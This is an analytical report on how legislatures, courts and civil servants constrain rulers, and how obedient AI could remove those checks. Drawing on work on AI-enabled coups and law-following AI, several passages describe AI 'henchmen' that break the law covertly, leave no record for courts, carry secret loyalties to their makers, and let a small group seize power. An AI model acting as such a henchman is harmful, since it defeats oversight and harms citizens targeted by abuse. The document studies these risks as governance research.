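# Veto Players, Bureaucracy and Courts as Checks on State Use of Obedient AI

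## Why rulers depend on other people, and what obedient AI could change

Political leaders rarely carry out their own decisions. A president or prime minister gives an order, and other people approve the money, write the letters, make the arrests and hear the appeals. Political scientists have long studied these people as checks on power. Legislatures and courts can block a decision outright, while officials can carry it out slowly, badly or not at all. If AI systems did much of the work that officials do, and did whatever their controllers told them, a leader would need the cooperation of fewer people.

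### One order, followed through

Suppose the head of a government wants the tax authority to audit all forty thousand donors to the main opposition party. The order first needs *authorisation*. The authority's director may have to sign it, a minister may have to release the register of donors, and if the law forbids choosing taxpayers by their politics, parliament would have to change the law. Next comes *execution*, in which people must match the register against the tax files, open the cases, read the bank statements and decide which oddities count as offences. The audits then face *review*, because some donors will go to court. The authority must explain to a judge why it chose these taxpayers, and must obey if the judge rules against it. Finally, the audits depend on the *supply* of tools. Human auditors need little beyond a database and a desk, but once software does the auditing, the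 order can also fail because the company behind the software sets terms for its use or withdraws it.

This four-part ordering was made for this comparison and doesn't match any standard scheme in political science. Its categories overlap a little. For example, a finance ministry's refusal to pay for extra auditors could fall under either authorisation or supply.

At some of these points a person has a right to say no. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls a person or body a *veto player* if the status quo cannot change without their agreement. Parliament is a veto player if the order needs a new law. The auditor is not a veto player, because nobody needs her agreement. But she can still start with the weakest files, ask for the instruction in writing, close cases for lack of evidence or send the list to a newspaper. *Institutional friction* is anything that delays, dilutes, exposes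 or stops a leader's order, whether or not anyone has a formal right to block it.

Much of the friction occurs even when no one dissents. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, observes that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. If the tax authority can do five thousand such audits a year, forty thousand will take eight years, which is probably longer than the leader has. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, so it would help the leader even if every official were already willing.

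AI affects vetoes and friction differently. When software replaces clerks and auditors, parliament keeps its vote, but the auditors lose their power to slow things down or talk to a journalist, because that power came with their jobs.

### Obedient AI

*Obedient AI* is AI that reliably carries out the intentions of whoever controls it, with no loyalty of its own to the law or the public. The closest term in legal scholarship is "AI henchmen", from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the ordinary idea of a loyal agent, which consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows its principal's instructions. When an instruction is illegal, a law-following AI refuses it, while a henchman treats the law purely as a source of risk to its principal and breaks it when the gain outweighs that risk.

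Henchmen would therefore break the law in ways that are hard to detect. Given the order about the donors, such a system would find a respectable reason for each file rather than write a memo naming the party. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes almost exactly this case, in which AI agents at the US tax service could pick out political opponents for audit and leave no record of a deliberate choice on which a constitutional challenge could rest. A change in how orders are carried out would thus weaken judicial review even if the courts themselves stayed the same.

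Replacing an official with an AI system can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that a prisoner goes without medicine and suffers permanent damage to his eyesight. Under US law, the prisoner can sue the warden for damages. If an AI system forged the note instead, he could not sue the system, because it is not a "person" under the statute. His claim against the medical staff would fail because they were deceived, and in a state with strong immunity he could not sue the state either. The case is hypothetical and depends on American doctrine, which legislators could amend, but it shows how much existing law assumes that a human directly causes the harm.

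AI alignment does not solve this problem. In its most common sense, alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, which doesn't help when the danger comes from the intentions of the leader who controls it. A system perfectly aligned with that leader would carry out all forty thousand audits competently. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want AI agents to follow their users' intentions in general, but conclude that this cannot protect society, because some users will want to do bad things. Forethought finds a risk of AI-enabled coups whether or not alignment succeeds, and adds that people are less likely to attempt a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. Engineers who make AI more reliable are therefore also removing a deterrent to coups.

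Developers don't have to build obedient AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law-review essay, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic itself asks. Whether models actually refuse has to be tested by experiment. Forethought expects strong pressure for government systems to respect the law, but doubts that this pressure will always be enough. Leaders can use their legitimate authority to push for systems that put their directives first. It is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. And people check less during a war or a pandemic. Obedient AI is therefore best treated as a limiting case, and how closely real systems approach it may depend on who writes their instructions.

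### The claim that AI could replace cooperation

"Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," a Forethought report states. Rulers need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society whatever its constitution says. The report's central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI would end this reliance. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone, and later replace even the allies who helped in the takeover.

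Dependence on other people also limits what a leader can ask for. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that leaders who want to grab power can seldom do so brazenly, because they need an ideology or justification that their helpers can support. He also mentions a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent was so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government. The soldiers had taken power, but the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson worries that replacing people with automated systems could remove the need for that cooperation.

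Human helpers also have reason to hesitate because they can go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues call fear of personal liability one of the most powerful constraints on lawless behaviour in humans, though they concede that immunities and indemnities often shield officials from civil suits. An auditor who knows that the donor list is illegal risks career and liberty by obeying, but an AI system has neither to lose.

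The central claim is an argument about future technology, as Forethought acknowledges. The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and cyber offence, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Its scenarios are illustrations, not statistical evidence. The order to audit donors requires far less, because it is desk work and the leader needs to automate only the part of the tax authority that selects and processes the cases. Davidson makes a similar point about armies in his AXRP interview, where he says it could be enough for a tenth of the forces to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

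A harder objection is that a leader with obedient AI would still need people to build the systems, run the data centres and keep the software secure. A leader who dismisses a thousand auditors may come to depend heavily on one company. Forethought counts this dependence as a possible safeguard, since a government cannot rewrite its supplier's terms of service alone, and recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. The same report warns that company heads might build in secret loyalties to themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns more generally that AI-enabled law enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the humans who control the agents, and those humans may not hold office. The claim that obedient AI frees rulers from depending on others seems most plausible in a weaker form, in which rulers could need the cooperation of far fewer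 people but would still need some.

### States that need their citizens less

AI could loosen these ties without anyone plotting it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider the whole population rather than just the ruler's staff. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly, perhaps more importantly, because states need them to pay taxes, fill the army and staff the offices. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they treat this reliance as a main reason why states became more inclusive, because a government that needs educated workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights.

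AI could reduce rulers' reliance on other people in several ways at once. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can fund itself from AI profits and has less need of a prosperous population. If they do the surveillance and policing, it has less to fear from crowds or from officers who refuse an order. Even well-meaning leaders would have reasons to automate the state, because rival states are doing it and automated administration is cheaper. It would also be easier to control, since AI officials, if the controls work, form no power base of their own. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. Each system might do just what its designers meant while the state as a whole became less responsive to the people it governs.

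The main real-world comparison for this argument is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. The comparison supports the part of the argument about money, but it is weaker evidence for the rest, because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks and spend part of their revenue on keeping the army and the elites loyal. A state with obedient AI might avoid that expense too, but no existing state provides evidence of what would follow.

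In the donors' case, Forethought's argument concerns the people who handle the order, while Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns what the government loses afterwards. Tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance, and if a government uses audits against its opponents, they may stop filing honest returns. The lost revenue matters much less to a government that can tax a handful of AI companies instead than to one that depends on those returns.

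### Three kinds of regime

Countries differ greatly in who could have stopped the order in the first place. Three types of regime are enough for a comparison, and the examples can be checked against the yearly classification by V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts 179 countries, as they stood at the end of 2025, into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies.

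In a *democracy*, incumbents can lose fair elections and must obey the law between them. Germany, which V-Dem lists as a liberal democracy, is a clear example. A *competitive authoritarian regime*, a term from political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, holds real multiparty elections, but incumbents abuse the state to tilt the contest. Auditing the opposition's donors would be a typical abuse. Türkiye is the example used here. V-Dem has no category of that name and classes Türkiye as an electoral autocracy, a wider group that also includes Russia, where the opposition has far less of a chance. A *closed autocracy*, such as China, has no multiparty election for the chief executive or the legislature. China has no legal opposition party with donors to audit, so the order would need a different target there, perhaps business owners close to a rival official.

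Countries move between these types, sometimes quickly. In 2025 the United States dropped out of V-Dem's liberal democracies for the first time in over fifty years, and it now counts as an electoral democracy. According to Our World in Data (2026), the differences between the two types include whether the legislature and the courts constrain the executive, which are the checks this report examines. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the American score fell 24 percent within one year and that the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st. Nord and colleagues count 35 closed autocracies, up from 22 in 2019.

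Some of the labels are also open to dispute, because V-Dem's scores have margins of error, and for 21 countries that margin includes the line between democracy and autocracy. V-Dem places Mexico and Indonesia just on the autocratic side and Kenya and Nigeria just on the democratic side. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is that the world has 87 democracies, but they say the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

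## Veto players and the power to change the rules

Most formal constitutional checks apply when an action is authorised. A leader who wants the police or the tax authority to use AI in a way the law forbids must first change the law, which requires certain people to agree. The best-known theory of when they will agree is Tsebelis's, set out in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He compared presidential and parliamentary systems, with one or two chambers and few or many parties, on one property, their capacity to change policy.

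### Ideal points and the winset

In the theory, the *status quo* is the policy already in force, and a veto player's *ideal point* is the policy that player would choose if deciding alone. A veto player accepts a proposal if it is closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. The *winset* is the set of outcomes that all veto players prefer to the status quo, and if the winset is empty, policy cannot change.

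This example uses an invented scale from 0 to 100 for the state's use of AI in its coercive functions, such as policing, tax enforcement and detention. At 0 the state uses no AI for this work, and at 100 AI does all of it under the full control of the executive. Current law stands at 20, where software might sort the files while human officers make every decision. The country has an American-style constitution, so a new law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the President.

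| Veto player | Ideal point | Prefers to a status quo of 20 | Prefers to a status quo of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 30 | 20 to 40 | 0 to 70 |
| Senate | 40 | 20 to 60 | 10 to 70 |
| President | 80 | 20 to 100 | 70 to 90 |
| All three (the winset) | | 20 to 40 | nothing |

The present law is at 20, and the House would like 30. A law at 40 would be as far from 30 as the present law is, so the House refuses anything from 40 upwards. The Senate would accept a law up to just under 60, and the President would accept anything above 20. Because a law needs the approval of all three, only points between 20 and 40 can pass.

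Which of those points becomes law depends on who makes the offer. A President who could make Congress a take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose 39, and the House would accept it as a tiny improvement. But in most presidential systems, Congress writes the bill and the President can only sign or veto it. The two chambers would settle somewhere between 30 and 40, and the President would sign because even 30 is better than 20.

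The size of the winset depends partly on the number of veto players. If the President decided alone, policy could go straight to 80. Adding the House cuts the range to 20–40. A further veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

The distance between veto players matters at least as much. If the House moved from 30 to 25, further from the President, the winset would shrink to 20–30. Suppose instead that one cohesive party holds all three offices, with ideal points of 70, 75 and 80. All three prefer anything above 20 to the present law, so the party can move policy from 20 to 80 with a single bill, even though the constitution still has the same three veto players with the same powers. Once the law is at 80, the President will veto any reduction. If voters later elect a House at 30 and a Senate at 40, the law stays at 80 until the new majorities can override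 the veto or win the presidency too.

The effect of cohesion, meaning how closely the members of one collective veto player agree, depends on the voting rule. In a chamber that decides by simple majority, disagreement can make change easier, because a proposer who fails to win one majority can look for another. This requires at least two policy dimensions, since on a single dimension the member in the middle decides. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) uses this point to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed in Congress while small changes later passed. Where a chamber needs a supermajority, disagreement makes change harder. The US Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a filibuster, so a bill may depend on the sixtieth senator. If that senator's preferred position is 22, no law at 24 or above can pass, whatever the average senator wants.

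Cohesion is also easy to confuse with discipline. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) distinguishes where members' preferences lie from how willing they are to obey their leaders. A president who can end the careers of disloyal members may get a law at 80 through a House whose members privately prefer 40.

### Counting the players

A list of a country's institutions does not show how many effective veto players it has. Tsebelis therefore counts in three steps:

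1. Identify the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires.
2. Where a stable majority controls one of them, replace the institution with the parties that make up that majority.
3. Remove every player that adds no constraint because its preferences lie within the range of the others'.

In Germany, the two parties that usually formed the lower house majority when Tsebelis wrote each count as a veto player. A third party counts if the upper house, which can veto much legislation, cannot reach a majority without it. Britain usually has one veto player, because a single disciplined party controls the Commons and the Lords can only delay legislation. The United States still has three, because its parties are not disciplined enough for the second step to apply.

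The third step is *absorption*. In the example, the House at 30 and the President at 80 absorb the Senate at 40, meaning that the Senate will agree to any change the other two agree on, wherever the status quo is. Suppose a proposal would move the law from 20 to 36. Everyone whose ideal point is above the midpoint, 28, prefers the proposal. Whenever the House and the President are both above the midpoint, the Senate is too, because it lies between them. Tsebelis proves the same result for any number of policy dimensions.

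An absorbed chamber has a formal veto that doesn't affect the outcome. The veto may still be worth keeping, because a change in preferences can end the absorption. If an election moved the Senate to 22, it would become the tightest constraint, and only laws between 20 and 24 could pass.

Leaders can also choose a procedure with fewer veto players. In the 1980s France had a Socialist president, François Mitterrand, and a right-wing parliamentary majority. The government tried to legislate by ordinance, which needs the president's signature, and Mitterrand refused to sign. It then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. Tsebelis notes that a single policy area can also have its own veto players, as American monetary policy does under an independent central bank. For AI in the police or the tax authority, the relevant veto players are therefore the people who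 must agree to a purchase or a change of procedure, and there may be far fewer of them than must agree to a statute.

### When the executive moves first

So far the President has waited for a law, but American presidents often act without one. Howell (2003), in *Power without Persuasion*, counts 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, about 130 a year, and these were only one of several instruments. Many of the orders were routine, but Harry Truman used one to desegregate the armed forces, and Franklin Roosevelt used one to remove and intern over 110,000 Japanese Americans. Howell points out that the president moves first, so Congress and the courts have to respond to a policy that already exists. The president also acts alone, without having to assemble a majority.

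In the example, suppose the President reads existing law generously and deploys AI up to 70. The status quo is now 70, so the last column of the table applies. The House and the Senate both want to lower it, while the President would accept only an increase, so the winset is empty. A President who could get no more than 40 from Congress now has 70, and the deployment stands unless Congress overrides a veto. No ordinary law can replace any policy between 30 and 80, because every change within that range makes either the House or the President worse off.

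An override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, work out how far this threat restrains a president. The *veto pivot* is the member whose vote decides whether a veto survives. Suppose the pivot sits at 60. If the President deploys to 70, the pivot will join the opponents to pass any law between 50 and 70, and they will choose one just above 50. If the President stops at 60, the pivot has nothing to gain from an override. The President therefore ends up about ten points lower by deploying to 70 than by stopping at 60. A deployment at 70 is safe only if the pivot in at least one chamber is at 70 or higher.

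Moe and Howell think Congress can do even less than this model implies. Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes. A bill to reverse the president has to survive committees, floor votes and filibusters across two chambers, and the president needs to stop it at only one of those points. Members also judge an order by what it does for their own voters and seldom consider how it affects the power of Congress. A member whose district wants more policing may welcome the deployment at 70 and give little thought to how it came about. In October 2025 the US Senate voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to justify tariffs on most trading partners, but House Republicans signalled that they would block the measure.

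The prospect of unilateral action can be enough to make Congress pass a law. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) gives the example of Roosevelt, who threatened in 1942 to impose price controls on farm products himself if Congress would not authorise them. Congress then passed the law. Legislators who expect the president to move policy to 70 anyway will compare a bill with 70 rather than 20, so they may find a law at 60 with some reporting duties attractive.

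Veto players thus protect whatever the status quo is, including one that the executive created alone. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, declines to call policy stability good or bad, since whether people want it depends on whether they like the current policy. Whether veto players help limit government AI depends on whether legal restrictions or deployment came first. The many veto players in an American-style system make a clear restriction on deployment hard to repeal, which preserves the limit as long as the executive obeys it. But if the executive deploys AI before any law restricts it, the same veto players make the deployment hard to stop.

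Presidents who act alone still face limits. A successor can revoke an order as easily as the president issued it. George W. Bush reversed a number of Clinton's environmental measures soon after taking office, and restored a ban on funding foreign abortion counselling that Clinton had lifted eight years earlier. Voters may also object. In the survey experiments reported in *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict*, respondents rated presidents lower for acting alone than for accepting the status quo. Even respondents who shared the president's policy goals generally did so.

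Money is the strongest limit in Moe and Howell's account. A president who needs new funds has to get Congress to act, so congressional paralysis works against the president here. John F. Kennedy got round this by setting up the Peace Corps from discretionary funds after Congress had failed three years in a row to create such a programme, and agencies can often apply a new rule within their existing budgets. Cheap AI could let presidents do more without new funds. Auditing all the opposition's donors quickly would take many more human auditors and therefore a large appropriation. If software could do the work on computers the tax authority already pays for, Congress might never get a vote on it. A system that needed new data centres would still require Congress to approve the money.

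### Why divided lawmakers strengthen courts and officials

Tsebelis predicts that courts and bureaucracies, which have no veto themselves, will be more independent where there are more veto players and their positions are further apart. When a court interprets a statute, lawmakers who dislike the result can pass a new law, but only if they agree on one. With the House at 30 and the President at 80, judges can interpret an ambiguous AI law anywhere between 30 and 80 without being overruled. Under the united party, the safe range shrinks to 70–80, and lawmakers would soon override a ruling at 40 with a new statute. Officials gain discretion in the same way, since they can exploit disagreements between their political masters.

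Until the mid-1980s, the European Union's member states legislated by unanimity and could agree on little, while the European Court of Justice pushed integration forward through its rulings. The court became less active after the states moved to qualified majority voting, which reduced the number of veto players. Tsebelis's American examples, the Supreme Court's rulings on school segregation and reproductive rights, fit his argument less well. The Court based both on the Constitution, and Congress cannot overrule a constitutional decision by ordinary law, however united it is. Tsebelis concedes that the evidence for officials is thinner. One study he cites found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament.

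Terry Moe had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion, that British civil servants are more independent than American ones, because American laws bind officials to detailed procedures and British laws do not. Tsebelis replies that a single governing party doesn't need to write procedures into law, because it can instruct the civil service directly and an instruction binds officials as much as a statute does. The next government could also repeal any procedures it did write into law. Several veto players, by contrast, want to fix the terms of their bargain before the balance of power shifts, so they write detailed rules where they can agree on them. If they also disagree about procedure, the law is vague and officials gain discretion.

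The reply works because it treats independence from written rules and independence from politicians as separate things. A British official may have few written rules to follow but still have to do what the minister currently wants, while an American official may have hundreds of pages of rules and can cite them when refusing a president.

Tsebelis and Moe both assume that when lawmakers leave a law vague, human officials decide how to apply it. If obedient AI applied the law instead, that discretion would pass to whoever wrote the system's instructions, which in most governments would be the executive. Divisions among lawmakers, which used to strengthen the civil service, would then strengthen the president. Detailed statutes would help only if someone outside the executive could check that the system's instructions matched them.

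### Criticisms of the theory

Ganghof accepts the basic claim that people with a veto use it to further their interests, but finds it close to common sense. It is harder to establish who has a veto and what they want. Preferences cannot be observed directly, so researchers tend to infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. If Congress failed to reverse the deployment at 70, a researcher could always say that the veto pivot must have been at 70 or above, even if the only evidence was that failure. But the pivot might equally have been at 50 and afraid of the president. To avoid circular reasoning, the researcher would need evidence from before the deployment, such as earlier votes on surveillance or campaign statements.

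Researchers have the same freedom in deciding whom to count. One study of pension reform found that the British government had made concessions although it seemed to face no other veto player. Its author then counted the government as several players, which made the case fit the theory. Ganghof also doubts that Tsebelis's own test could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis compared labour laws across Europe and found that the most divided governments passed about one law fewer than single-party governments. He measured the divisions using rough expert scores of parties' left-right positions. Ganghof suspects that if the result had gone the other way, people would have blamed the scores rather than the theory.

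Absorption can also mislead. Tsebelis expects parties to appoint judges who share their views, which would place a constitutional court within the range of the other players. Ganghof's counterexample is German tax policy, where politicians and judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally. The politicians kept making exceptions because they also had to consider budgets and elections, while the judges had to find a legally defensible rule. The court became a crucial veto player even though it shared the parties' principles. A court and a government that both value public safety might likewise disagree over AI policing, because only the court has to justify each detention in law.

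A veto player may also reject a law that it prefers to the present one. In the basic theory, the House accepts a law at 39, which is one point better for it than the present law. But an opposition party that controls the House may expect voters to give the president all the credit, and so want more in return for agreeing. Ganghof measures this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the largest distance from its ideal point that a player will tolerate, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In the basic theory the ratio is one. If the House has a ratio of 0.6, it will tolerate a distance of six points instead of ten, and only laws between 24 and 36 can pass. Electoral rivalry can therefore make a check stronger than policy preferences alone suggest.

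A shock that changes everyone's preferences does the reverse. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs about as much as Margaret Thatcher did in Britain. One study found smaller cuts where there were more veto players. Ganghof disputes this, arguing that finance ministers of all parties had come to believe that cuts were necessary, so the number of veto players hardly mattered. Such a shift in preferences may be the most serious weakness of vetoes as a check on AI. If a war or a rival state's automated army persuaded the House to move from 30 to 70, the House would still have its veto but would not want to use it.

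Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, object that the theory leaves out how politicians deal with each other over time. Politicians who expect to share power again have reason to cooperate, so a country with many veto players can keep its promises and still adapt when circumstances change. In their view Chile does both better than Argentina, and across countries they find no sign that having more veto players makes a country less able to adapt. By the same reasoning, the united party that could move policy from 20 to 80 might hold back if its members expected to lose the next election and hand an AI police force to their opponents. They would lose that reason for restraint if they thought the new system would keep them in office.

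These objections weaken the theory as a way of predicting particular votes. They matter less here, where the aim is to work out what follows if the players have certain preferences. The reasoning about the deployment at 70 holds for anyone who accepts the assumed positions, and a critic can change a number and see whether the result changes.

The theory also explains only how policy changes, and doesn't cover disobedience. Once all the veto players agree on a policy, the model treats it as being in effect, but in practice somebody still has to carry it out. Howell acknowledges this in describing Clinton's attempt to lift the ban on gay people serving in the military, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, fiercely opposed. Clinton was their commander-in-chief and did not formally need their agreement, so no count of veto players would have included them. Tsebelis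 deliberately left such people out because influential ministers or army officers matter in some countries and not in others, and he wanted a method that worked everywhere. His theory can identify which orders a leader may lawfully give and who could lawfully reverse them, but not whether officials will obey them.

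## How officials slow, change or expose an order

Officials sometimes ignore even a president's wishes. In September 1972 John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of hundreds of people who had worked for or given money to Nixon's Democratic opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and later handed it to a congressional committee. The tax service never acted on the list, although neither Walters nor Shultz had a veto over Nixon, who had appointed both men and could have dismissed them.

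### The principal-agent problem

An auditor knows far more about a donor's tax file than the leader who wants it opened. She may also have different goals, such as an honest tax system or a quiet life. The leader can check her work thoroughly only by paying someone else to read the same bank statements.

Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The principal, here the leader, hands a task to an agent and has trouble judging how well the agent did it. If the auditor reports that 38 of the 40 donors she audited filed honest returns, the leader can't easily tell whether she is protecting them or they really are honest. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) applies an older distinction between formal and real authority. Politicians keep the formal right to give orders, but their real authority can be severely limited if many subordinates no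 longer share the organisation's priorities and aren't paid according to results.

Quiet resistance is hard to prevent when few decisions are rechecked. Suppose the tax authority can afford to recheck one closed file in fifty, and an auditor caught closing a sound case loses a year's pay. Closing one file then costs her, on average, about a week's pay. If a clear conscience is worth more to her than that, she closes it. The chance that a recheck catches her at least once rises to 18 percent after ten files and 87 percent after a hundred. One auditor can therefore protect a few donors fairly safely, but not all of them.

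A leader can respond by checking more files, raising the penalty or choosing auditors who share the leader's aims. Obedient AI would be an extreme version of the last option, since by definition it has no aims of its own.

### What officials can do

Delay carries the least risk for officials, because government is slow anyway. Potter argues in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that American agencies time their regulations deliberately, hurrying when the political climate suits them and otherwise stalling in the hope that it will improve. A Cato Institute review of her later book describes some of their tools, including the choice of publication date and the length of the public comment period. Delay alone can defeat an order that has a deadline. Forty thousand audits are much less useful to a leader if they start after the election, and in South Korea in 2024 some soldiers moved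 slowly, which gave parliament time to vote down martial law.

Delay by officials can help a president as well as obstruct him. The Cato Institute review also describes how regulators held back an environmental rule, which would have raised petrol prices slightly, until after the 2012 election. Seven administration officials confirmed in interviews that politics had played a role.

Officials can also work to rule, which means following every procedure exactly. An auditor who sends each donor the full set of notices, waits out every deadline for a reply and asks a lawyer about each doubtful receipt slows the audits without disobeying anyone. Officials can go a little further by reinterpreting the order. If told to audit donors with "irregular" accounts, a department head can define "irregular" so narrowly that two hundred people qualify instead of forty thousand.

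Open refusal is riskier because the leader knows whom to punish. The White House complained in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on changes to the civil service that career staff in Donald Trump's first term refused to help prosecute racial discrimination in higher education, or to draft new rules on sex discrimination in schools, because they disagreed with the policy. Leaking lets an official act without being identified. Spenkuch and colleagues cite press reports that, in response to Trump's rollback of environmental rules, some staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to comply, some passed confidential information to journalists and some left.

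An official who resigns over an order can keep a clear conscience but gives up the position. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The resignations did not save the prosecutor's job, but they showed the public that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Spenkuch and colleagues mention a diplomat who resigned over Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement but urged his colleagues to stay and improve things a little from within.

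### Where officials get their autonomy

*Bureaucratic autonomy* is officials' freedom to act on their own judgement rather than on the wishes of political leaders. Scholars have used the term in several senses, which Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama try to clarify in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2023). In the donors' case, how much the law leaves to the auditor's judgement is separate from how safely she can use that judgement against her superiors' wishes. An auditor with wide discretion but no job security will probably use that discretion as the leader wants.

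Legislators determine much of officials' discretion when they write laws. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared the length of laws on health insurance for the poor across American states, and of labour laws across parliamentary democracies. They expected legislators to write longer, more detailed laws if they distrusted the officials who would apply them and had the staff and expertise to do so. Officials therefore have discretion partly because politicians either trust them or cannot spell out what they want.

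A strong reputation also protects an agency. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American departments between 1862 and 1928, describes how the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained autonomy. Their officials became known for doing something nobody else could do, and they won support from groups that crossed party lines. Farmers wanted rural mail delivery, and women's clubs and doctors backed the campaign for pure food laws. Politicians then found these departments hard to overrule. The Department of the Interior lacked such a reputation and had less freedom. For the same reason, a tax authority that both parties trust to be fair would be harder to turn against donors, although taxpayers seldom organize to support one.

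Tenure protects individual officials. For much of the nineteenth century, American parties handed out federal jobs to their supporters under the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of 1883 freed federal employees from any obligation to give money or political service to a party. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can remove most career staff only for a reason connected with the efficiency of the service, and only after giving them notice and a chance to reply. The White House complains that removals and appeals often take a year or more, but that delay protects an auditor who has just refused an illegal order.

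Tenure seems to have kept party politics out of most federal jobs, at least until 2019. Spenkuch and colleagues matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people. Political appointees, who have no job protection, were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The share of Democrats among career civil servants stayed nearly constant whoever was president, and belonging to the president's party made no difference to their promotions.

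### What researchers have measured

Because the shares of Democrats and Republicans among officials stay constant, many officials at any given time work for a president from the other party. To find out how this affects their work, Spenkuch and colleagues studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose and supervise government contractors. Their main analysis covers about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction. They compared each officer's work under presidents of different parties, so lasting differences in ability between officers don't affect the results. They also controlled for anything that affected all contracts in the same month.

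Cost overruns were larger by about 1 percent of a contract's initial value when the officer handling it and the president belonged to different parties. On a million-dollar contract, this adds about $11,000 to an average overrun of $186,000, an increase of about 6 percent. Most of the effect came from contracts above $25,000, which leave more to the officer's judgement. Delays were also about 4 percent longer on contracts planned to last at least 148 days. The effects were similar in size for Democrats under Republican presidents and Republicans under Democratic ones.

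The likely cause was low morale rather than sabotage. Officers did not get harder contracts under the other party's president, and in staff surveys people reported less effort and less attachment to their organisation's mission when they were politically at odds with the president. The study found no meaningful rise in departures around changes of president, except among the most senior career executives at the end of Barack Obama's term.

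The 6 percent larger overrun occurred when procurement officers were doing ordinary, lawful work for a president they hadn't voted for. An overrun of that size would not stop an order to audit the opposition. But the result measures only the effect of disagreement, and may be a poor guide to how the same people would respond to an order they thought criminal. The personnel data also omit the names of law enforcement officers and staff in some sensitive departments, including Defense, so there is no comparable estimate for many of the people whose refusal would matter most to a ruler.

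Potter studied delay in more than 11,000 rules issued by 150 federal bureaus. Using event history analysis, which estimates what makes an event happen sooner or later, she found that rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to object to the agency's plans. Complexity did not explain the difference. The agencies were mostly protecting rules they wanted to write. The finding therefore shows that officials can control the pace of government for their own purposes, but not how long they could delay a rule that a determined president wanted.

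Pollsters can ask officials directly whether they would resist an order, but officials may not do what they say they would. The White House cites a poll in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump if they considered it bad policy. It does not name the poll, and it used the figure to argue for making dismissals easier. Refusing a real order could also end a career, a risk the respondents did not face when answering the poll.

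Officials in Brazil came under real pressure during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, from 2019 to 2022. In *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance* (2024), Bersch and Gabriela Lotta describe resistance in the environmental agencies. *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (2023), by Joana Story, Lotta and Gustavo Tavares, found that abusive treatment by politically appointed bosses led officials to disengage and keep quiet. Disengaged officials do the leader's work badly, but they also don't warn anyone about it.

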